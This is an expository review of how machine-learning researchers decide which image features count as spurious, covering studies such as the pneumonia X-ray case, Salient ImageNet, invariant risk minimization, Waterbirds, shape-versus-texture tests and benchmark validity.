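In its statistical sense, "spurious" means non-causal. The usual way to check for causation is to change one quantity and see whether another changes. Researchers who train a classifier on a fixed set of photographs cannot do this. For example, they cannot retake a photograph of a tench without the angler who is holding it. Bell and Wang note that some methods try to infer causes from such data, but leading models rarely benefit from them. Researchers therefore usually have some other reason for calling a feature spurious.

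### Four grounds in 287 papers

To find out why researchers call a correlation spurious, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, an online index of research, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 at random, kept 49 after discarding irrelevant papers and weak preprints, and added 16 often-cited works from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on four grounds for calling a correlation spurious. With an assistant, they applied the same scheme to the other 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

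| Ground | Correlations a model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those that matter to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | Those that reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

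The counts add up to more than 287 because one paper can give several grounds. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, for example, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from the statistical definition. They also describe backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as "non-essential", which is a claim about relevance, and explain that correlations with them tend to change when real-world data shift, which is a claim about generalisability. Their formal definition requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. But the attribute does predict the label in the training data, or no model would learn it, so the definition must refer to other data, which it does not specify.

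Bell and Wang acknowledge that they studied what researchers publish, not how they reason in the laboratory. Many papers never define spuriousness, so they often had to infer a ground from how a paper justified its method, and other readers might have counted differently. They settled on the four grounds after reading 65 papers and looked for further grounds in the rest, but fitting a paper into an existing category is easier than noticing that it needs a new one. Their search terms would also miss some work that describes the same problem under other names, such as "dataset bias". These weaknesses could change the order of the four grounds, but they probably do not explain why so few papers use a causal definition.

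### One X-ray study and four remedies

Bell and Wang use a well-known medical case to show how the grounds for calling a feature spurious differ. In their account, a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Ye and colleagues give a similar account, but the original study supports a more complicated one.

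Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The pneumonia label applied to 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random image with the label gets a higher score than a random image without it. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the held-out images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

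The picture of the token came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, so the study does not show that the pneumonia network used the token. The hospital network was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The token strongly influenced its predictions, but the token was not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

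Zech and colleagues found better evidence in a further experiment that networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but was only 0.641 on images from Indiana.

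Researchers who object to the token as irrelevant to lung disease would probably mask everything outside the lungs. The result for the 49 regions suggests that masking would not be enough, because the hospital can probably be identified from the lungs alone. Researchers concerned with generalisability could instead balance the pneumonia rates in the training data and then test the network at other hospitals, without finding out which feature caused the problem.

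If doctors use the network only at the two original institutions, where the correlation holds, generalisability is not a concern. The overall AUC of 0.931 would still be misleading, because much of it comes from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. That ranking doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows where the patient is. Within each institution, the AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

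If a feature counts as spurious because human experts wouldn't use it, the remedy might be to train the network to use the parts of the image that radiologists use. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a token, but Zech and colleagues point out that doctors also consider a patient's history and symptoms. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use when a patient is too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A doctor might reasonably consider that instability, so a mark showing that a scan was portable could be acceptable by this standard but irrelevant to someone who wants the network to look only for disease in the lungs.

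Developers concerned about harm would count the patients whom the network misdiagnoses in use, and might tolerate an odd feature that hurt nobody. This criterion can conflict with generalisability. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. That correlation may hold at every hospital, but in an emergency department the network could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

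The labels also contributed to the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, software marked an image as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser rule than the other institutions used. A stricter rule would probably have weakened the correlation on the same X-rays.

### How crowd workers sorted 5,000 features

For ImageNet, Singla and Feizi had crowd workers decide which features were spurious. They began with a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because the features of such networks tend to correspond to things people can recognise. The network's second-to-last layer computes 2,048 features. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average strength by its weight in the class's score and selected the five features with the highest products.

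Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw two panels for each pair of class and feature. One showed the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of the areas responsible, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. The other described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links, and three example photographs. Workers said whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, part of a separate object, or background, then gave their reasons and rated their confidence.

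Five workers judged each pair. A feature counted as core if at least three chose the main object, and as spurious if at least three chose either of the other answers. Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes this way, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,370 were core and 630 were spurious. At least one feature was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 classes.

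A feature counted as spurious if the workers said it was not part of the object. They were not asked whether the feature would predict the class in other photographs, whether they would use it themselves, or whether using it could hurt anyone. A worker who correctly said that the water around a duck is background was therefore also voting to label the water as spurious.

A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 percent of images in the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Singla and Feizi conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features for this class. The experiment shows that the network relies on the surroundings, which would be a problem for drakes on grass, but it does not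 show that water is a poor predictor of drakes in the photographs people usually take.

The judgements also depend on the class. Workers judged one feature, which seems to respond to mountains, to be spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". They judged all five features for "space bar" to be spurious, presumably because they regarded the rest of the keyboard as a separate object. If the class had been "keyboard", the other keys would have been part of the main object.

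Singla and colleagues sometimes want a model to use a feature that their own definition makes spurious. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it can be so bright that it hides the match, and then it is good evidence that a match is there. Their training method adds noise outside an image's core regions, which are based on workers' answers about what belongs to the object, so that the network learns to depend less on the rest of the image. It leaves an image unchanged if its core regions are unknown. With this method, accuracy rose by 12 points on images with noise outside the core regions and did not fall on ordinary images.

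### The intended solution

Geirhos and colleagues classify each rule a network might learn by which images it works on. Many rules fail even on the training images. Others work on those images but fail on new ones of the same kind. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on both but fails when conditions change, unlike the intended solution, which still works under the changed conditions.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates shortcuts with an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. Smell worked well for getting through the maze, but it counted as a shortcut because the researchers wanted to measure colour vision, and it stopped working once they controlled for it.

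Under this definition, a shortcut both fails to generalise and differs from what the designers intended. The two usually go together, but a rule based on the chest tube could work at every hospital and still not be what they intended.

Geirhos and colleagues often use human vision as a guide to what designers intend. A standard network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, and they argue that a rule based only on texture misses what people mean by recognising objects. Ye and colleagues list texture among the non-essential features, but workers answering Singla and Feizi's question would probably label a cat's fur a core feature, because it is part of the cat. Geirhos and colleagues do not treat human vision as the standard for every task, and note that in medicine designers may want a system that does better than people.

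### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see textures, but networks also respond to patterns that people do not notice. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to see can make a network give a different answer. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors often come from real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as flaws in the network.

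One formal definition covers tasks with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature is a function f of the image x, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible change to the image from an allowed set. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both reduce the loss.

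To test whether non-robust features alone can predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they changed a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on many such pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
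|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The network trained with fixed wrong labels reached 43.7 percent. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible animal would call the dogs in the test set "cats" and get them wrong. The network must therefore have learned from the invisible changes, and these must resemble patterns in ordinary photographs.

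An adversarial example need not use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network and do not directly use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and their argument requires only that useful non-robust features exist.

Whether such a feature counts as signal depends on the criterion researchers use. It generalises to new photographs of the same kind, but not to photographs that someone has tampered with. Whether relying on it causes harm depends on whether anyone has a motive to tamper, and people are less likely to have one for an archive of fishing pictures than for a system that checks identity photographs.

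The features count as spurious under a standard of human-likeness because people do not use them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use them if they could recognise them, and suggests that limits in human perception or cognition may be why they do not. If so, the fact that people do not use the features is a weak argument for making a machine ignore them.

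Whether a pattern is relevant depends on where it comes from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that are closely connected to visible, meaningful features from patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. A fine detail of fur would be an example of the first, and compression traces from a website's pictures would be an example of the second. Either could predict "cat" in the same test, so accuracy would not show which one a network had learned.

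Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose which changes are too small to matter. Training a network to resist those changes makes it rely more on features that people can see, but these are not necessarily part of the object. Singla and colleagues found that such training made ResNets more sensitive to features that their workers had labelled spurious.

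### Whether invariance removes the judgement

Arjovsky and colleagues propose a way to identify spurious features without asking anyone about intentions or objects. They divide the training data into environments, such as different places or times, and keep only features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. If Φ(X) stands for the features that a model computes from an image X, then the average label Y among images with the same value of Φ(X) should not change from one environment to another. A feature that breaks this rule counts as spurious.

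They tested the method on telling handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that read every digit correctly could score only 75 percent. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of the test images.

Ordinary training gave 87.4 percent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 percent in the test. The new method, invariant risk minimization, gave 70.8 percent in the training environments and 66.9 percent in the test. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0 percent in the test, so the new method had removed most of the reliance on colour. No one had specified that colour was the spurious feature, so the result supports the view that data can help decide which features are spurious.

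But Arjovsky and colleagues chose to change the link between colour and label from one environment to the next and to keep the link between digit and label fixed. If they had done the opposite, with colour matching the label in 75 percent of images everywhere and the digit matching it in 80 or 90 percent, the same rule would have favoured colour and rejected the shape of the digit. The network that relied on colour would also have scored higher if colour had matched the label in the test as it did in training.

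Researchers have to choose how to divide their data into environments, because a random division would give every part the same statistics. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can also destroy the relationship researchers hope to find. Researchers therefore need to know enough about the problem to pick environments that differ in the right ways.

The method can fail to reject the chest tube. If the environments are hospitals that all treat collapsed lungs with tubes, the link between tube and diagnosis may be stable across them. The link would break if one environment consisted of patients before treatment and another of patients after it, but somebody would have to think of that comparison. The statistical definition does not settle whether the tube is spurious either, because the collapsed lung is the reason for the tube, which makes the correlation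 between them causal.

Arjovsky and colleagues also define the environments that should count in principle as all those that a "valid" intervention could produce. Such an intervention may change almost anything except how the label depends, on average, on its direct causes. Applying this definition requires already knowing those causes, and Bell and Wang object that researchers almost never do.

In photographs, which features count as causes depends on what the label records. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation in which a student argues that predicting people's labels is a causal problem, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels. On that view, anything in a picture that sways an annotator is a cause of the label. When a beach led ReImageNet's annotators to label a white cream "sunscreen", the beach was a cause of the label even though it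 did not make the cream sunscreen. Designers therefore have to decide whether the model should predict what an annotator would say or what is in the picture.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the method works for linear models when there are enough environments and they vary sufficiently, but could not extend the proof to nonlinear models such as neural networks. Singla and colleagues cite a later result that the method can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data. When the two are similar, they expect ordinary training to do as well.

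Even so, it is often easier to choose environments than to judge features one by one. A hospital may know where it plans to use a network without knowing what the network detects. Comparing those places can also reveal features nobody had thought of. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards in every test image. They then looked through the images by hand and discovered that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

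## Tests built on backgrounds, groups and conflicting cues

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary held-out photographs whether a network relies on a spurious feature, so they build separate tests. In some, they sort the test images by the unwanted feature. In others, they edit the images so that the feature and the label no longer go together. Either way, they must first decide which feature is unwanted, and the score depends on that decision.

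### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, which Kirichenko and colleagues later used, by pasting birds onto images of water (oceans or lakes) or land (forests). The label is "waterbird" for species on a list of seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and "landbird" for all others, including kingfishers. In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues put 95 percent of each class on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts.

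| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, or min Acc(g), where Acc(g) is the share of images in group g that the model gets right.

A classifier that looked only at the background would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95 percent. It would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Scoring the two classes separately would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would get 95 percent of each class right. The problem shows up only if someone records the background of each picture. If they had instead recorded which way each bird was facing, and this was unrelated to the background, all four groups of class and direction would have scored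 about 95 percent.

Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on land and half on water in the test set, to have enough of the rare combinations to measure. The background classifier would get 50 percent of those pictures right. But when they report an average, they weight each group by its share of the training set, which would bring the classifier's score back to 95 percent.

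A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.3 percent accuracy but reached only 60.0 percent on its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness did not show in its training accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also tried group DRO, the training method that concentrates on the worst group. They combined it with a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 percent. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3 percent. Group DRO requires a group label for every training picture.

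The word "waterbird" describes where a bird lives, so a birdwatcher could reasonably treat a lake as evidence. In the Waterbirds test set, a lake is a poor guide because the birds were pasted onto new backgrounds. Researchers can tell a model to ignore the background if it accepts instructions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a Waterbirds prompt for an MLLM that adds "Ignore the background for your answer." A classifier trained on the Waterbirds pictures gets no such instruction, and it could learn to ignore the background only from the 240 of 4,795 training pictures in which the background conflicts with the label.

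Sagawa and colleagues made a similar test from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the forbidden cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8 percent accuracy on average and 41.1 percent in the worst group. CelebA's annotations include both hair colour and gender, so the researchers could have made gender the task and hair colour the forbidden cue.

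The annotation of the forbidden cue does not always have to be exact. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes they did not consider spurious, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9 percent accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent with the gender annotations and 37.8 percent for ordinary training. However, the researchers did need an attribute related to gender.

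In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark. Outside annotators assigned each person one of two genders, which Bell and colleagues say reinforces views of gender that could harm people who do not fit them. This objection to the categories would apply even if the benchmark perfectly measured how much a model relies on them.

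### How much a background reveals

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how well networks can classify objects from their surroundings. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, vehicle and fish, and used ImageNet's bounding boxes to remove the objects. In one version they filled each box with pieces of the surrounding background. In a picture of an angler with a tench, most of the angler would remain as part of the background.

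Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks trained on ordinary pictures also used backgrounds by pasting each object onto a background from another picture, either from the same class or from a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two cases is the "BG-gap". This comparison is better than one between pasted pictures and originals, because the cutting and pasting affects both sets.

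For ResNet-50, the gap was 14.3 points after training on the nine broad classes and 6.0 points after training on the full ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues left this difference unexplained. They tested two plausible explanations in a preliminary experiment and found no evidence for either. One was that ImageNet's finer labels, such as dog breeds, require a network to use more detail from the object, and the other was that ImageNet has more images.

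About 35 percent of the pictures seemed to need their backgrounds, since a network classified them correctly as they were but failed when the object was on a random background. This probably overestimates how many objects are unrecognisable on their own, because the new background could mislead the network. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5 percent of the objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, since an object counts if even one of the many backgrounds causes this error.

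Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested degrees of mismatch between objects and backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps using an image generator, and pasted in objects from other classes. From the empty scenes alone, six representative models named the missing object 13.3 percent of the time on average, choosing from 1,000 classes. With new objects pasted in, accuracy fell steadily as the new object became less like the one it replaced. All 35 models tested showed this decline, which was about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar pairs.

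Bersch and colleagues measured how alike two classes were by comparing the weights that ten ImageNet classifiers gave them in the last layer. Classes are close on this measure if the classifiers use similar features to recognise them. When they used distances in WordNet or between class names instead, the curves had different shapes. They repeated the test with features from networks trained without labels, and the decline returned once they fitted a classifier to those features. The steady decline therefore depends on a measure of similarity that comes from classifying pictures, and this measure need not match what a person would consider an odd combination.

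### Context as evidence

Bersch and colleagues also put objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Researchers who consider backgrounds irrelevant would see this drop as overreliance on them, but it could also mean the models had been making good use of the scene.

People also use backgrounds to recognise objects. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) reports that human observers usually recognised objects better in fitting surroundings and worse in unfitting ones. The effect occurred even when the surroundings appeared before the object. Wanting a model to see as people do is therefore no reason to make it ignore backgrounds altogether.

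Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against the habit of dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations". In a picture of a dog with its owners, for example, the owners may be more useful than anything about the dog if the task is to say whose dog it is. But the paper also shows a cheetah after a snowfall, which a model that relies on the snow might label "snow leopard".

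The system is designed to use context without depending on it. A detector finds objects without naming them, and a classifier then classifies both the cropped objects and the full picture. The system keeps the more confident answer, after adjusting for how clearly the detector found an object. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for one type of network when it used the full picture, only the crop, or both. The networks that used crops had also been trained on crops.

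| Test pictures | Full picture | Crop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| FungiTastic, species of fungi | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied positions and settings | 25.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that earlier networks got wrong | 10.4 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Spawrious, dogs on changed backgrounds | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Cropping hurt most on the fungi. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that many species grow in particular surroundings, though they add that the detector located fungi less precisely. Cropping helped most on *Spawrious* (2023), a set of artificial pictures in which each breed of dog is paired with one kind of background in training and another in testing. Its makers considered earlier tests with coloured digits too simple to represent real backgrounds.

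Removing misleading backgrounds explains only part of the gain from cropping. On ObjectNet, a standard center crop that ignores the object's position raised accuracy from 25.7 to 37.5 percent, so much of the improvement may come from making the object larger. Some of the gain from using both views may also come from combining two predictions, as Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge.

Using both views worked best on ImageNet and the fungi, but scored 11 points lower on Spawrious than using the crop alone. The system cannot determine from a single picture whether the usual link between object and background still holds. Someone who identifies fungi in the forests where the training pictures were taken should probably keep the background, while the crop may be safer for a camera in an unfamiliar place. A test that reports only accuracy on mismatched backgrounds would favour the crop for both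 uses.

### Shape against texture

Other tests set two properties of the object itself against each other. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, including the cat with an elephant's skin. People and CNNs (convolutional neural networks, a family of image classifiers that includes ResNet-50) then assigned each image to one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle or clock.

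The score, called shape bias, is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People scored 95.9 percent and ResNet-50 scored 22.1 percent. The researchers had told people that there was "no right or wrong answer", but they treated the networks' preference for texture as something to overcome. They trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The new network's shape bias was 81 percent.

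This network's top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network, because texture had been useful for predicting ImageNet's labels. A network trained on both kinds of picture, and then again on the ordinary ones, reached 76.7 percent. It also scored 75.1 on a test of drawing boxes around objects, compared with 70.7 for the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues note that these boxes follow an object's outline, so shape should matter more for that task.

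In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three faults in the original test. First, the texture images also contained colours and small shapes. The "texture" of a man-made object was often a picture of many copies of it, so a network could give the texture answer "bottle" by recognising the shape of one small bottle. Second, the algorithm spread the texture over the background, so texture filled more of the picture than the shape did. Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

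Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting pictures into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, such as the parts of an object. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with text.

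| Cue disrupted | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the second claim, since the same design behaved quite differently after better training. The comparison between cues is less secure because the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the finer shuffling left about 18 percent of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture. Shuffling also creates edges that don't occur in natural pictures. When texture was smoothed away, the basic ResNet-50's performance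 still fell much more than people's did.

The same research gives a stronger reason not to treat reliance on texture as an error. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s in the same way on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour than the others did, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Many classes in aerial images, such as fields and residential areas, have characteristic patterns but no standard outline. A network that ignored those patterns would do worse at the task, even if its shape bias looked more human.

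Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape-bias ratio. A model that gives the shape answer for 80 percent of images and the texture answer for 20 percent gets the same score as one that gives them for 8 and 2 percent, although the second model hardly recognises either cue. Shape bias can also rise only because the model has become worse at recognising texture.

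The list of permitted answers also affects measured shape bias, which is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. When models could choose from the full label set, they gave the shape answer for 4 percent of the conflicting images on average and the texture answer for 21 percent. When the researchers considered only the preselected classes, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 16 percent with the full list and 40 percent with the short one. The images and models are the same in both cases, so the label set accounts for the difference.

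Kim and colleagues also asked people to identify the shapes and textures in these images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People may therefore have favoured shape in the original experiment partly because they could not make out the texture.

For their own test, Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They score shape and texture separately, using the model's full list of classes. The cues in this test are much easier to recognise, partly because the researchers selected classes that suit them. A network's texture score on strawberries and coral is weak evidence about whether it should use texture to recognise a cat.

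### Benchmarks that disagree

If several benchmarks measure how well methods deal with spurious features, they should favour roughly the same methods. Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that the benchmarks often do not. The last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, which shows objects and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

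Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. First, a model trained in the ordinary way should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no problem to solve. Second, different methods should get different scores. Third, the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that measure something similar, a property called convergent validity.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they compare an ordinary model with one whose training gives rare groups more weight:

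K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model)],

where the labels and images are those of the worst test group. K is high if the reweighted model predicts these labels much better, which suggests that the spurious feature is what makes the task hard. It is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Low accuracy on NICO++ must therefore have some other main cause, and a method designed to remove reliance on backgrounds may have little to offer there. The disagreement with Waterbirds is less puzzling if the two benchmarks pose different problems.

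One benchmark, ImageNetBG, failed all three criteria. It consists of the unedited pictures from Xiao and colleagues' nine classes and does not record their backgrounds. The groups are just the classes, and ordinary training did about equally well on all of them. Such groups cannot show reliance on the background, as with the background classifier on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues did not evaluate Xiao and colleagues' tests with swapped backgrounds, so this result does not count against those tests.

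Two more benchmarks failed only on convergent validity. One was MultiNLI, a language test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Its designers did not intend it to test for spurious features, and Bell and colleagues say their criticism concerns its later use for that purpose. The other was a control they built with images of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. Models could not detect the continent well enough to exploit it, so a sound criterion should reject this benchmark, as convergent validity did.

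The boundary between passing and failing is not sharp. On the second criterion, the methods' scores had a standard deviation of 2.16 points on ImageNetBG, which failed, and 2.96 on the control, which passed. The practical benefit was also small on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world and the only new case tested. Choosing a method by its average over all benchmarks gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.65 percent, while choosing the best method on the benchmark with the closest K gave 59.25 percent.

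Most recent research on construct validity concerns language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 AI benchmarks for convergent validity and for discriminant validity, which requires that tests of different things not agree. Bell and colleagues apply a similar idea to vision, expecting benchmarks with very different values of K to disagree.

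*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a further requirement, content validity: a test should cover all the important aspects of what it measures. Waterbirds has poor content validity as a measure of resistance to spurious features in general. It covers only one unwanted feature, with two values, so a network could do well in all four groups while relying on another feature that nobody recorded.

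Agreement between benchmarks cannot show that the unwanted feature was rightly chosen, either. Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds called Citybirds, with streets and farmland in place of water and forest. The two benchmarks have the same K and the same score for convergent validity, but the designers of both had already decided that the scene behind a bird should not count.

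## Models without a fixed label set

Waterbirds and Citybirds test classifiers that choose from a list of classes, but many current models do not learn from such a list. Some learn from photographs alone. Others learn from photographs with captions, so they can learn words such as "angler", which ImageNet's list leaves out. MLLMs can answer questions about a picture in their own words. People still help decide which parts of a picture count for these models, because they choose how to alter the photographs, what to write in the captions and what to ask.

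### Learning from altered copies

Contrastive learning is a common way to train a network without labels. A program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey. The network converts each version into a code, which is a list of numbers. Training rewards it for giving similar codes to two versions of the same photograph and different codes to versions of different photographs. A typical loss for one version is

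−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity between its code and its partner's, and each s⁻ is its similarity to a version of another photograph. The number τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with each photograph as its own class.

Suppose two photographs show the same model of car, one red and one yellow, and the network's code records only colour. Let the similarity be 1 for matching colours and 0 otherwise, and let τ be 0.5. If the alterations leave colour alone, the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a code that ignores colour and so is identical for both cars. But if the alterations make each version red or yellow at random, the colour code's average loss rises to 0.91, and ignoring colour gives the lower loss. The photographs are the same in both cases, so it is the choice of alterations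 that makes colour irrelevant.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, also use telling red cars from yellow ones as an example of a task on which such networks can do poorly. Their network produces several codes, each sensitive to one kind of alteration and unaffected by the others. Combining the codes gave the best results across the tasks they tried. Designers can therefore postpone deciding which alterations matter, but only among the kinds they included.

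The best alterations depend on the pictures. According to *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), changing colours helps with most ImageNet classes but harms the features a network learns for flowers, and rotating the pictures has the opposite effect. This is probably because colour helps identify a flower, while a flower seen from above looks much the same when rotated.

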